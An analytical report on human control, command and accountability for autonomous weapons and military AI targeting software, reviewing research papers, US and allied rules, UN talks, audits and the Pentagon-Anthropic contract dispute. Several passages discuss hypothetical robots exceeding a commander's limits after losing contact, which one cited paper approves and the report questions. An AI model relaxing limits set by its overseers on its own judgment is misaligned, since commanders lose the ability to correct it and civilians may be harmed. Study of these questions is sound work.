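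For example, if civilians wander into a search area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that nobody has arrived since the commander last checked is about 95% after half an hour, but only 37% after ten hours. If the area is twice as large and arrivals are twice as frequent, the figures fall to about 90% and 14%. An army could use estimates like these to limit how far and how long a weapon may search on one order. Such limits would be easier to enforce than a definition of "attack".

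### Control by a whole team

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that it is a mistake to look for all human control in one operator's switch. They cite a count of 24 stages between a government's decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, with people making moral decisions throughout.

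Van Diggelen and colleagues' rule for a mixed team is that people, not machines, make every moral decision. A moral decision is one that affects human values, which include privacy and safety as well as life. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo that hits a ship carries out the choice of the person who launched it. A mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound has a little more room for interpretation, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. They concede there is no clear boundary, so experts have to judge each case.

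Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem comes up, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. People have more time to think when they decide in advance, but they know less about the situation than they would in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

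To plan this, they draw diagrams of who does which task and when one team member hands it to another. In one example, a drone is surveying an area at low altitude when civilians appear. The operator could notice them, take over, and choose between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy. The drone could instead detect the civilians itself and ask the operator to choose. Or the operator could rule before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians. Only this last option works without a radio link, and it requires a drone that can recognise civilians.

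Designers can avoid some of these problems by restricting where a machine acts by itself. Navies use the automatic mode of Goalkeeper, a system that shoots down missiles, only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Targets there are easy to identify, and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also asked eight soldiers to try out a team of people and dog-shaped robots. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, where some robots were out of sight or had lost their network connection. Some soldiers did not want to have to approve many of a robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they did not know what an unseen robot was doing. These wishes conflict, because a robot has to send messages to keep a soldier informed. The researchers decided to limit communication in the next design and suggested relying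 more on prior control. Eight people's impressions can reasonably guide improvements to a design, but they do not show that such a team would make fewer mistakes.

### Command within limits

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong aim for machines that can act independently. By control, they mean that a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene. An enemy can try to jam any radio link that lets a person intervene, and a fast machine loses its advantage if it has to wait for a human. They would rather treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command. It could divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Robots would have an equivalent of rank to show which missions they are fit for.

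Their objections apply well to an operator who has to watch a machine all the time, but much less to Roff and Moyes or van Diggelen and colleagues, who all accept that people can exercise control in advance. The real disagreement is about what a machine may do when its orders no longer fit the situation.

Hepworth and colleagues invent an evacuation in which a robot vehicle loses its link and takes a 7% detour despite a limit of 5%, and they approve of its choice. On an hour's journey the extra 2% is 72 seconds, and many commanders would welcome that judgment in a subordinate. But the story contains no civilians, and a machine that may relax a limit on travel time should not necessarily be allowed to relax a limit on harm. Hepworth and colleagues do want ethical and legal guardrails, but their story does not show how the vehicle would know which limits it may relax.

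### Trust in one direction

Hepworth and colleagues revise an assessment that Robert Bunker wrote for the Association of the United States Army in 2020 to find out how well mission command suits machines. Each entry shows whether a principle of mission command can apply to a machine.

| Principle of mission command | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
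| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues upgraded four entries to "yes", partly because AI has improved and partly because the vehicle in their story meets the principles. AI has improved since 2020, but the fictional vehicle meets the principles only because they wrote it that way. The entry on shared understanding is especially doubtful. Elsewhere in the chapter, they write that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding and that nobody has defined the machine's side.

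Both assessments rule out mutual trust. This is awkward for the proposal, because five of the six Western doctrines compared include it, and no other principle appears in more of them. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can still have confidence in a machine that has proved reliable. They think this one-way trust may be enough for a mission like the one in their story, "provided reliability and human oversight are maintained". But human oversight lapsed in that story when the vehicle entered the radio dead zone.

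How much this matters depends on what trust is for. Trust lets a superior rely on a subordinate, and good test results can justify the same reliance on a machine in conditions like those of the tests. Trust also encourages subordinates to act, because they expect their superior to defend an honest mistake. A machine doesn't need this encouragement, because it has no career at risk. But trust can also help subordinates catch a bad order, as when a captain who has served under a colonel for a year notices that an order is out of character and asks what has changed. A machine that cannot trust its commander cannot become suspicious in this way, so it would need another safeguard against a mistaken or forged order.

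Soldiers may also trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to familiar data when it chooses whom to follow. The soldiers start to treat it like a loyal dog.

### Does the unit answer, or a person?

Hepworth and colleagues claim that meaningful human command ensures accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", meaning the unit as a whole. They also write that humans retain accountability throughout. Both could be true, but neither identifies the individual who is accountable, even though the Australian doctrine they build on gives command to a single person.

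Suppose the vehicle breaks an axle early in the detour and the wounded soldier dies. The commander chose the vehicle and the route and can explain both choices, but learned of the detour only after it had begun. Investigators would also need to question whoever allowed the software to exceed a commander's limit when its radio failed. This may be an engineer, or an official who certified the vehicle months earlier, and is probably not someone in the unit. If the army holds only the unit accountable, it may never question that person.

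An army could keep the idea of command and still solve this problem by naming one person to answer for the commander's intent, another for the limits in the software and a third for the rule on lost links. Roff and Moyes report that Roff has suggested a comparison with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A navy can hold people accountable for failing to train or care for such an animal properly, even though nobody directs its every movement.

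### Writing an advance control directive

The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier chapter of that title by Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Her main concern is time. Software that defends a computer network may act too fast for anyone to follow, while an underwater vehicle may do so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. People can practise quick reactions but cannot speed up careful moral reasoning, so she wants them to do that reasoning beforehand and write down the results.

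Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A military directive would come out of a planning process with roughly these steps:

1. Staff collect information on their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain, and build a simulation of the area.
2. The commander goes through possible events with lawyers, engineers and specialists in simulation, decision-making and military operations. They slow down a cyberattack and speed up a long patrol so that people can follow both.
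3. The commander decides what the machine should do in each case, and the team turns these decisions into triggers and permitted actions.
4. The team uses the simulation to check that the machine carries out the orders correctly.
5. The commander who prepared the directive signs it. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should also understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the machine.
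6. The machine records what it does while out of contact, and the commander receives the record when the link returns.

The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. It would also cover safety, the recovery of a damaged machine and the records the machine must keep. Such a directive is more useful than unit-level accountability, because people have to settle who answers for what before anything goes wrong.

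A commander's signature on a directive means little if the commander did not know what the machine might do. Devitt borrows the medical rule that misleading or insufficient information undermines consent. If the manufacturer had hidden a failed test, the commander would not truly have authorised what followed. She also holds that people are not morally responsible for decisions that others forced on them. Unless armies took both conditions seriously, a directive could create a moral crumple zone, in which a misinformed or coerced commander is blamed because they signed.

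The comparison with medicine has a limit that Devitt only partly addresses. She accepts that patients put their own bodies at risk and commanders usually do not, but replies that commanders risk moral injury and legal responsibility. But patients also consent for themselves, while civilians who might die under a military directive have not consented. A commander who signs carefully can therefore become answerable for the harm without making it any more acceptable to those civilians. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive. She does not claim that the directive justifies the weapon. Australia, her case study, has not committed to the idea.

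### When events fall outside the directive

Patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s, but these have mostly failed to improve the outcomes that matter, according to a 2020 review by the physician R. Sean Morrison that Devitt cites. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations with doctors rarely cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind or depart from its authorised actions, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they can plan for. This deals with changes of mind, but changing circumstances were at least as big a problem in hospitals, and they are hard to avoid in war.

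Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark and whether civilians are nearby, combine in 1,024 ways. At five minutes each, the team would need about 85 hours to plan for them all. A general rule saves much of this work. If the commander rules that the machine must never fire when civilians are nearby, the team no longer has to decide whether it may fire in 512 of the combinations.

Even so, the team may overlook an eleventh fact. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help Australian citizens on a stranded boat nearby, even if that reveals its position. If the team never thought of stranded boats, the vessel has no instructions about them. Devitt raises the question to show that commanders must plan for what a machine fails to do as well as for what it does.

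Devitt proposes no general rule for events that the directive does not cover. Since the machine cannot depart from its authorised actions, it would presumably either carry on or stop, with very different results. Every directive therefore needs a default for such events. Stopping may be a good default for a vehicle on a track, but not for an aircraft in flight.

The machine also has to detect when it is in a situation its planners did not consider. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. In familiar conditions, a commander could reasonably rely on that figure. But the enemy might have put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or fog might make the software mistake every vehicle for a truck. The machine would then apply the wrong part of the directive without detecting the error.

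Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that commanders and autonomous systems both need to be agile. It is hard for a machine to be agile if it cannot deviate from what its commander has authorised, which is a good argument for giving it an intent as well as a list of instructions.

### A robot loses its link and meets civilians

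Suppose a captain sends an armed robot vehicle to destroy a rocket launcher in a farmyard before the launcher can fire on a town at dusk. The farm looks empty. The radio link fails on the way, and when the robot arrives, its camera detects a family sheltering in a barn beside the launcher. None of the papers discusses this exact case, but their principles lead to different instructions.

Under meaningful human control, the robot should not fire. The captain judged the attack when the farm seemed empty, and nobody has judged it since. Roff and Moyes would let an automatic process stop the attack, but would not let the robot attack a different launcher instead. Van Diggelen and colleagues count a decision not to act as a moral decision if it affects human values, and holding fire here could lead to deaths in the town. A person must therefore have decided in advance that the robot should hold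 fire if it meets civilians.

Under meaningful human command, the robot has a purpose as well as a target. It could wait for the family to leave, look for a position from which its shot would miss the barn, or block the launcher's way out. It would report to the captain when the link returned. This offers the best hope of saving both the family and the town. But the robot has to interpret the captain's wish to avoid civilian harm while a town is in danger, and nobody can correct it if it gets this wrong. It might fire if it treated the limit on harm the way the evacuation vehicle treated the limit on travel time.

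With an advance control directive, the result depends on what the commander wrote. If the commander wrote that the robot should wait until ten minutes before dusk and then withdraw, it will withdraw then, even if the family leaves a minute later. If the planners never considered civilians at the farm, the robot will follow its default, or will attack as planned because the directive doesn't forbid it.

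| | May the robot fire? | May it try another way to stop the launcher? | Who should answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | No, because nobody has judged the new situation | Only in ways a person has already approved | The captain, and whoever designed the automatic stop |
| Meaningful human command | Only if the captain's intent and limits allow it | Yes, within those limits | The captain, and whoever certified the robot to interpret orders |
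| Advance control directive | Only if the directive permits it | Only in ways the directive lists | The commander who signed the directive |

An army can apply different principles to different things the robot does. Nobody can take back a shot, so there is a strong case for requiring a fresh human judgement before the robot fires near civilians. The robot can correct most mistakes in movement and observation, so it could safely have more freedom there. A directive could record which limits the robot may relax and which it may not. Under this arrangement, some launchers will fire on towns that a robot with fewer limits might have saved. The commander should understand and accept this when signing the directive.

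All three principles also depend on the robot recognising the family. Suppose on 100 missions, robots lose their links and then meet civilians. They recognise the civilians on 90. On the other ten, a robot may fire under any of the three principles, because it has detected no change.

### What the organisation has to prepare

Somebody has to run the tests, train the captain and decide who may delegate what. George (2026), in *Governing Transformation in Contact*, proposes five principles for organisations that spread decisions across a network. He is a professor of management, and he draws on 50 academic papers and on Ukraine's experience of changing its methods while fighting. He wrote for American government agencies that have to work together, but the principles also apply fairly well to mixed teams:

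1. **Calibrated authority delegation.** Leaders define decision rights for each type of action and level of risk. Front-line teams may adapt their tactics, but decisions to use force need a fast route to someone more senior.
2. **Trust architecture.** Organisations check how much they trust each other before they share authority, and build trust through joint exercises and exchanges of staff.
3. **Information flow discipline.** Rules determine who sends what to whom, so that decision-makers do not drown in data.
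4. **Dual-track professional judgement.** People learn to switch between quick intuition and slower analysis, and to treat an AI's output as one input to their decision.
5. **Accountable digital leadership.** Leaders understand the technology well enough to know when to override it, and accept personal accountability for the results.

In the farmyard case, the first principle would help the army decide beforehand that the robot may choose its own route but not a new target. It would not help once the link had failed, because the robot could no longer reach anyone more senior. The second principle matters most if the robot belongs to an ally. The fifth sets a high standard, because George argues that leaders abdicate command if they authorise a target recommended by AI without understanding the software's training data, confidence thresholds and ways of failing. A captain who knows only that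 the software is usually right would not meet that standard.

George acknowledges that researchers have rarely tested such arrangements under electronic warfare or cyberattack. He recommends exercises with poor information, contradictory intelligence and AI recommendations that are sometimes wrong. An exercise that also cut the robot's link would show whether people had delegated the right decisions.

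Australian researchers have applied a set of principles to a particular system. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the Australian defence department released in 2021, consists largely of questions for project managers on 20 topics, grouped under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) carried out the first formal application of the method in *Case Study*. Devitt had helped to write the method, so this was not an independent test.

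Gaetjens and colleagues examined an imagined command system based on Allied IMPACT, research software that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States developed together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle normally needs a team of about four, so they estimate that one operator could replace 68 people or more. The operator calls a "play" (a term from American football), such as "search an area", and the software suggests a vehicle and a plan. Another program checks the plan against policies such as airspace rules. A third takes the operator through nine required steps before a weapon is released.

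The nine steps give the operator a real chance to stop and think. But if each takes ten seconds, the operator spends 90 seconds on one target, while the other 16 vehicles get little attention. Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the most helpful to a decision-maker. A less efficient one may be better if it is more consistent with how people ought to make decisions.

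Gaetjens and colleagues found three critical gaps in Australian defence policy and warned that these could significantly damage the armed forces' operations and reputation. The forces needed a framework for accountability when people make decisions with AI or AI makes them. They also needed better education and training for operators, commanders and developers, and proper management of the data behind AI systems, from collection to use.

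The study had one full-time researcher for about three months, and part of the system existed only on paper, so it cannot show that the method prevents harm. It did find that the software could take an operator through every step needed to release a weapon while the armed forces still lacked a policy on who would answer for the decision.

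## What do governments' rules require, and are they enforced?

Governments have written many rules about who may decide and who must answer when machines take part in war. The most detailed apply to weapons that select their own targets. Fewer cover software that recommends a target to a person, and almost none identify the individual who must answer for a particular strike.

### The American directive

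The Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. A person must assess the place where the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, and the weapon may then act by itself. American policy therefore does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

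Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That reason is sensible when one rule has to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town. But the vagueness also makes a breach very hard to prove, since an investigator has no fixed level to compare the officer's judgment with.

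Other parts of the directive are more precise. A weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other constraints that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. An armed robot that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. But if a family has moved into the farmyard the robot was sent to attack, the rule protects them only if the commander had required the farmyard to be empty.

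The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must also do so before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. If engineers later change the algorithms, or commanders change the missions or targets, so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again. This rule would cover a deliberate redesign, but it is harder to apply to software that changes itself a little every night, because somebody has to notice when the combined changes have taken the weapon outside its approval.

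Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. They may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, so the scope of the exemption depends on how broadly a group can be defined. Anyone who wants to avoid the review's six senior signatures has a reason to define it broadly. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may then search for individual tanks, they are choosing targets without having passed the review required for weapons that do so. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would bear command responsibility if the drones' attacks then broke the law.

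The largest omission is decision support. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Maven can recommend a target and a munition but does not fire weapons, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. Partly for this reason, CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

Maven does come under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020. The first requires personnel to use appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. It covers the engineer, the data team, the captain and the colonel, but doesn't specify what each is responsible for.

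### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Accountability is one of the memorandum's four "pillars", and under the memorandum commanders and agency heads remain accountable. But the obligations listed under that pillar mostly concern Americans at home: no censorship, no ideological bias, no unlawful surveillance, and respect for civil liberties and privacy. Foreign civilians benefit mainly from a general requirement that AI systems operate within applicable law. The memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

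NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the armed forces had already revised in April without publishing it. The doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The drafters acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but did not supply any.

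A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so a later official could drop the practice without violating the directive.

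Testing rules are also easier to set aside. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. The Pentagon's January AI strategy created the board and also called for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules, although Kane and Chaudhry do not report that it has done so.

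Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old obstacles but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. A general-purpose model does many tasks and changes often, so a single test before delivery is a poor guide to how it will behave a year later. The June memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but they note that it does not make a particular office responsible for this or fund the work.

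Congress could turn some of this policy into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step, but a committee's approval does not bind the Pentagon.

### What the allies have agreed

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states pledge to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train personnel to resist automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep these pledges.

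NATO governments adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. These also apply to AI in general, including targeting programs. The second principle calls for clear human responsibility but lets each member decide who is responsible. If an officer from one country approves a target that another country's software nominated, both governments can follow the principle and still disagree about who should answer for the decision.

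Britain has gone further inside its own defence ministry. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, sets mandatory requirements for the ministry's use of AI, including software that only makes recommendations. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

Of these rules, the British one comes closest to naming a person, because it makes a senior officer answerable for how the organisation manages AI. If British software learned something false overnight and nominated a van full of farm workers as a target, an inquiry could ask that officer why the organisation had allowed untested updates. It would also need to question the captain who approved the strike, because the senior officer does not answer for that decision.

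### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that have joined the protocol. When one of these states studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

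Jenks raised the problem of software that keeps learning after its review. A review of this kind suits such software less well than it suits a new shell. A careful lawyer might approve the software on condition that the army freezes it or repeats certain tests after every update, but somebody then has to enforce that condition in the field.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 36 covers decision support. There is a good argument for treating a program that ranks targets as part of a method of warfare, because it influences the choice of whom to attack. A program that displays fuel stocks has a much weaker connection to any attack. Maven does both, so a state could reasonably review some of its functions but not others.

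States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body examines them. States can also set short deadlines for them. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days after lawyers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may well be enough to review a net or a jammer, but it is a short time to find out when a learning system might mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

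The same memo assigns every approval hurdle a responsible owner and a deadline, and it requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation. Officials can therefore attach a name to a decision, but here they did so mainly to prevent delay. An official who fears having to defend a refusal may find it easier to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by requiring a signed explanation for approvals too.

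### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Their expert group later drafted elements of a possible agreement using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term preferred by supporters of meaningful human control. Like "appropriate levels" in the American directive, "context-appropriate" does not specify how much human involvement is required.

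The drafts of 2024 and 2025 made the formula more specific. Under them, states would limit the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. An investigator could check whether a weapon had stayed within these limits. If a commander had allowed a drone to search for 30 minutes and it attacked something after 50, the investigator could identify the breach without having to interpret the word "appropriate".

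The experts reached consensus on a set of elements before the convention's review conference of November 2026 but left open whether an agreement would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

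The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop it and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

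Both reactions are fair. For the first time, the parties have agreed to write a text. But the states that opposed a binding text can still block one in 2028, and the two years give armies time to buy weapons they will then be reluctant to give up.

Even a strong treaty on these lines would leave much of the problem unaddressed, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A program that recommends targets falls outside the talks if an officer approves each one, however little time the officer spends on it.

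### Russia, China and the wider votes

Russia has defended the Geneva forum against rivals. In 2023, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia voted against it, arguing that the text would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia can in effect veto decisions in Geneva, but not in the General Assembly. In 2026 it also opposed binding rules in Geneva.

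China abstained in 2023. It has said it supports a ban, but in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks it limited the ban to "unacceptable" weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army could keep almost any weapon out of this category by fitting an off switch. China would permit other autonomous weapons if they remain under human control and comply with the law of war.

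The General Assembly has meanwhile pressed for faster progress. In November 2025 the same committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to finish their elements with a view to negotiations. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are recommendations, so even a large majority cannot bind the countries that vote no.

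A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. About 60 states endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Does it name an answerable person? |
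|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon | No, unless the software is part of a weapon | Officials who approve a weapon, but nobody for a particular strike |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | No, only a responsible human chain of command |
| NATO principles | No | Yes | No |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes, inside the defence ministry | Yes | A senior officer for each main organisation |
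| Article 36 | Yes, for parties to the protocol | Disputed | No |
| Geneva elements | Not yet, and perhaps never | No | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No | No |
| REAIM declarations | No | Yes | No |

### Does anyone check?

The United States publishes more about its own failures than most military powers do, so the best evidence on enforcement is American. This evidence does not show that other armed forces enforce their rules better.

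The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on 14 October 2026 on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office reorganised. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's implementation plan, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

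The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and that some of the ten were at an early stage. Ten answers are too few to show how common these problems are. But monitoring is the main way to find out that a system has begun to fail, so the three officials' uncertainty about it is worrying.

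Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets are in a memo, not a departmental instruction. Officials understand that they should follow the tenets, but a project manager who does not follow them breaks no formal rule.

The Pentagon's inspector general found a similar decline in the department's programme to reduce civilian harm. The department adopted a plan in 2022 and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training. Federal law requires the department to operate the center. In a review released in May 2026, the inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times.

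Each loss makes the others worse. Without the staff, fewer people can investigate a strike. Without the platform, those who remain will struggle to see that five incidents in different regions had the same cause. If they do notice, there is no committee to order a change across the services. The centre could end up doing very little, even though the law keeps it open.

Auditors and inspectors general can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot hold a commander accountable for a strike. Any further action depends on Congress or the Pentagon.

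### Reporting AI's part in civilian deaths

Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties under Section 1057 of a defence authorisation act. The Pentagon has to describe its investigations and its efforts to reduce harm, but it does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement.

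Lawmakers have little information about how the military uses AI. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school at Minab as a target. By the time of the hearing, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, not governments.

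Klasing's proposal is good, but a simple yes or no on whether AI was used would mislead people. Suppose an air force carries out 10,000 strikes in a year and uses AI in 9,000 of them. Civilians die in 90 of the strikes with AI and in ten of those without. A list of incidents would show AI in 90% of them and make it look dangerous, although the rate is 1% either way. Readers would also need the number of strikes, with and without AI, that harmed nobody. Even then, the comparison would be rough, because commanders may use AI for harder or easier targets.

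A useful entry would record what the software did, since displaying a map is very different from nominating the target. It would also record how old the information was, how long the reviewer had, and which office approved the software for this use. The Pentagon could keep some details classified and still give them to the congressional committees that oversee it.

The report would count only the deaths the Pentagon acknowledges. If a depleted staff investigates fewer strikes, the published count could fall even as the number of people killed rises.

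### May a supplier limit what a commander decides?

When official rules do not prohibit a use, a supplier may try to prohibit it by contract. Anthropic's contract for its language model Claude included safeguards against its use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the two safeguards, according to Arms Control Today.

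On 27 February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's model. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

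Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. This is a serious concern because a company is outside the chain of command and voters cannot remove its executives. The wording of its limits is also open to dispute. If the company's lawyers decided that the scattered tanks in Just Security's example made a swarm "fully autonomous", and the commander read the phrase differently, the commander could lose the software halfway through an attack.

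Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said the company had not objected to particular operations. On this view, a limit on that use is like a manufacturer's warning that an engine will fail above a certain altitude. The company may know more than the buyer about how its product fails, and it should not have to sell it for a use it considers unsafe.

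"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it may appear. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, though the general law of war still applies. American policy permits them after review, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually judge whether a use was lawful. Anthropic's term ruled out a use that the government's rules allow.

The timing of a limit matters. If the army knows before it signs that a model is not for autonomous weapons, it can buy another one, and the commander plans with whatever the army has bought. But a supplier that can switch the model off during a battle takes over part of the commander's decision. The June memorandum addresses this danger by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

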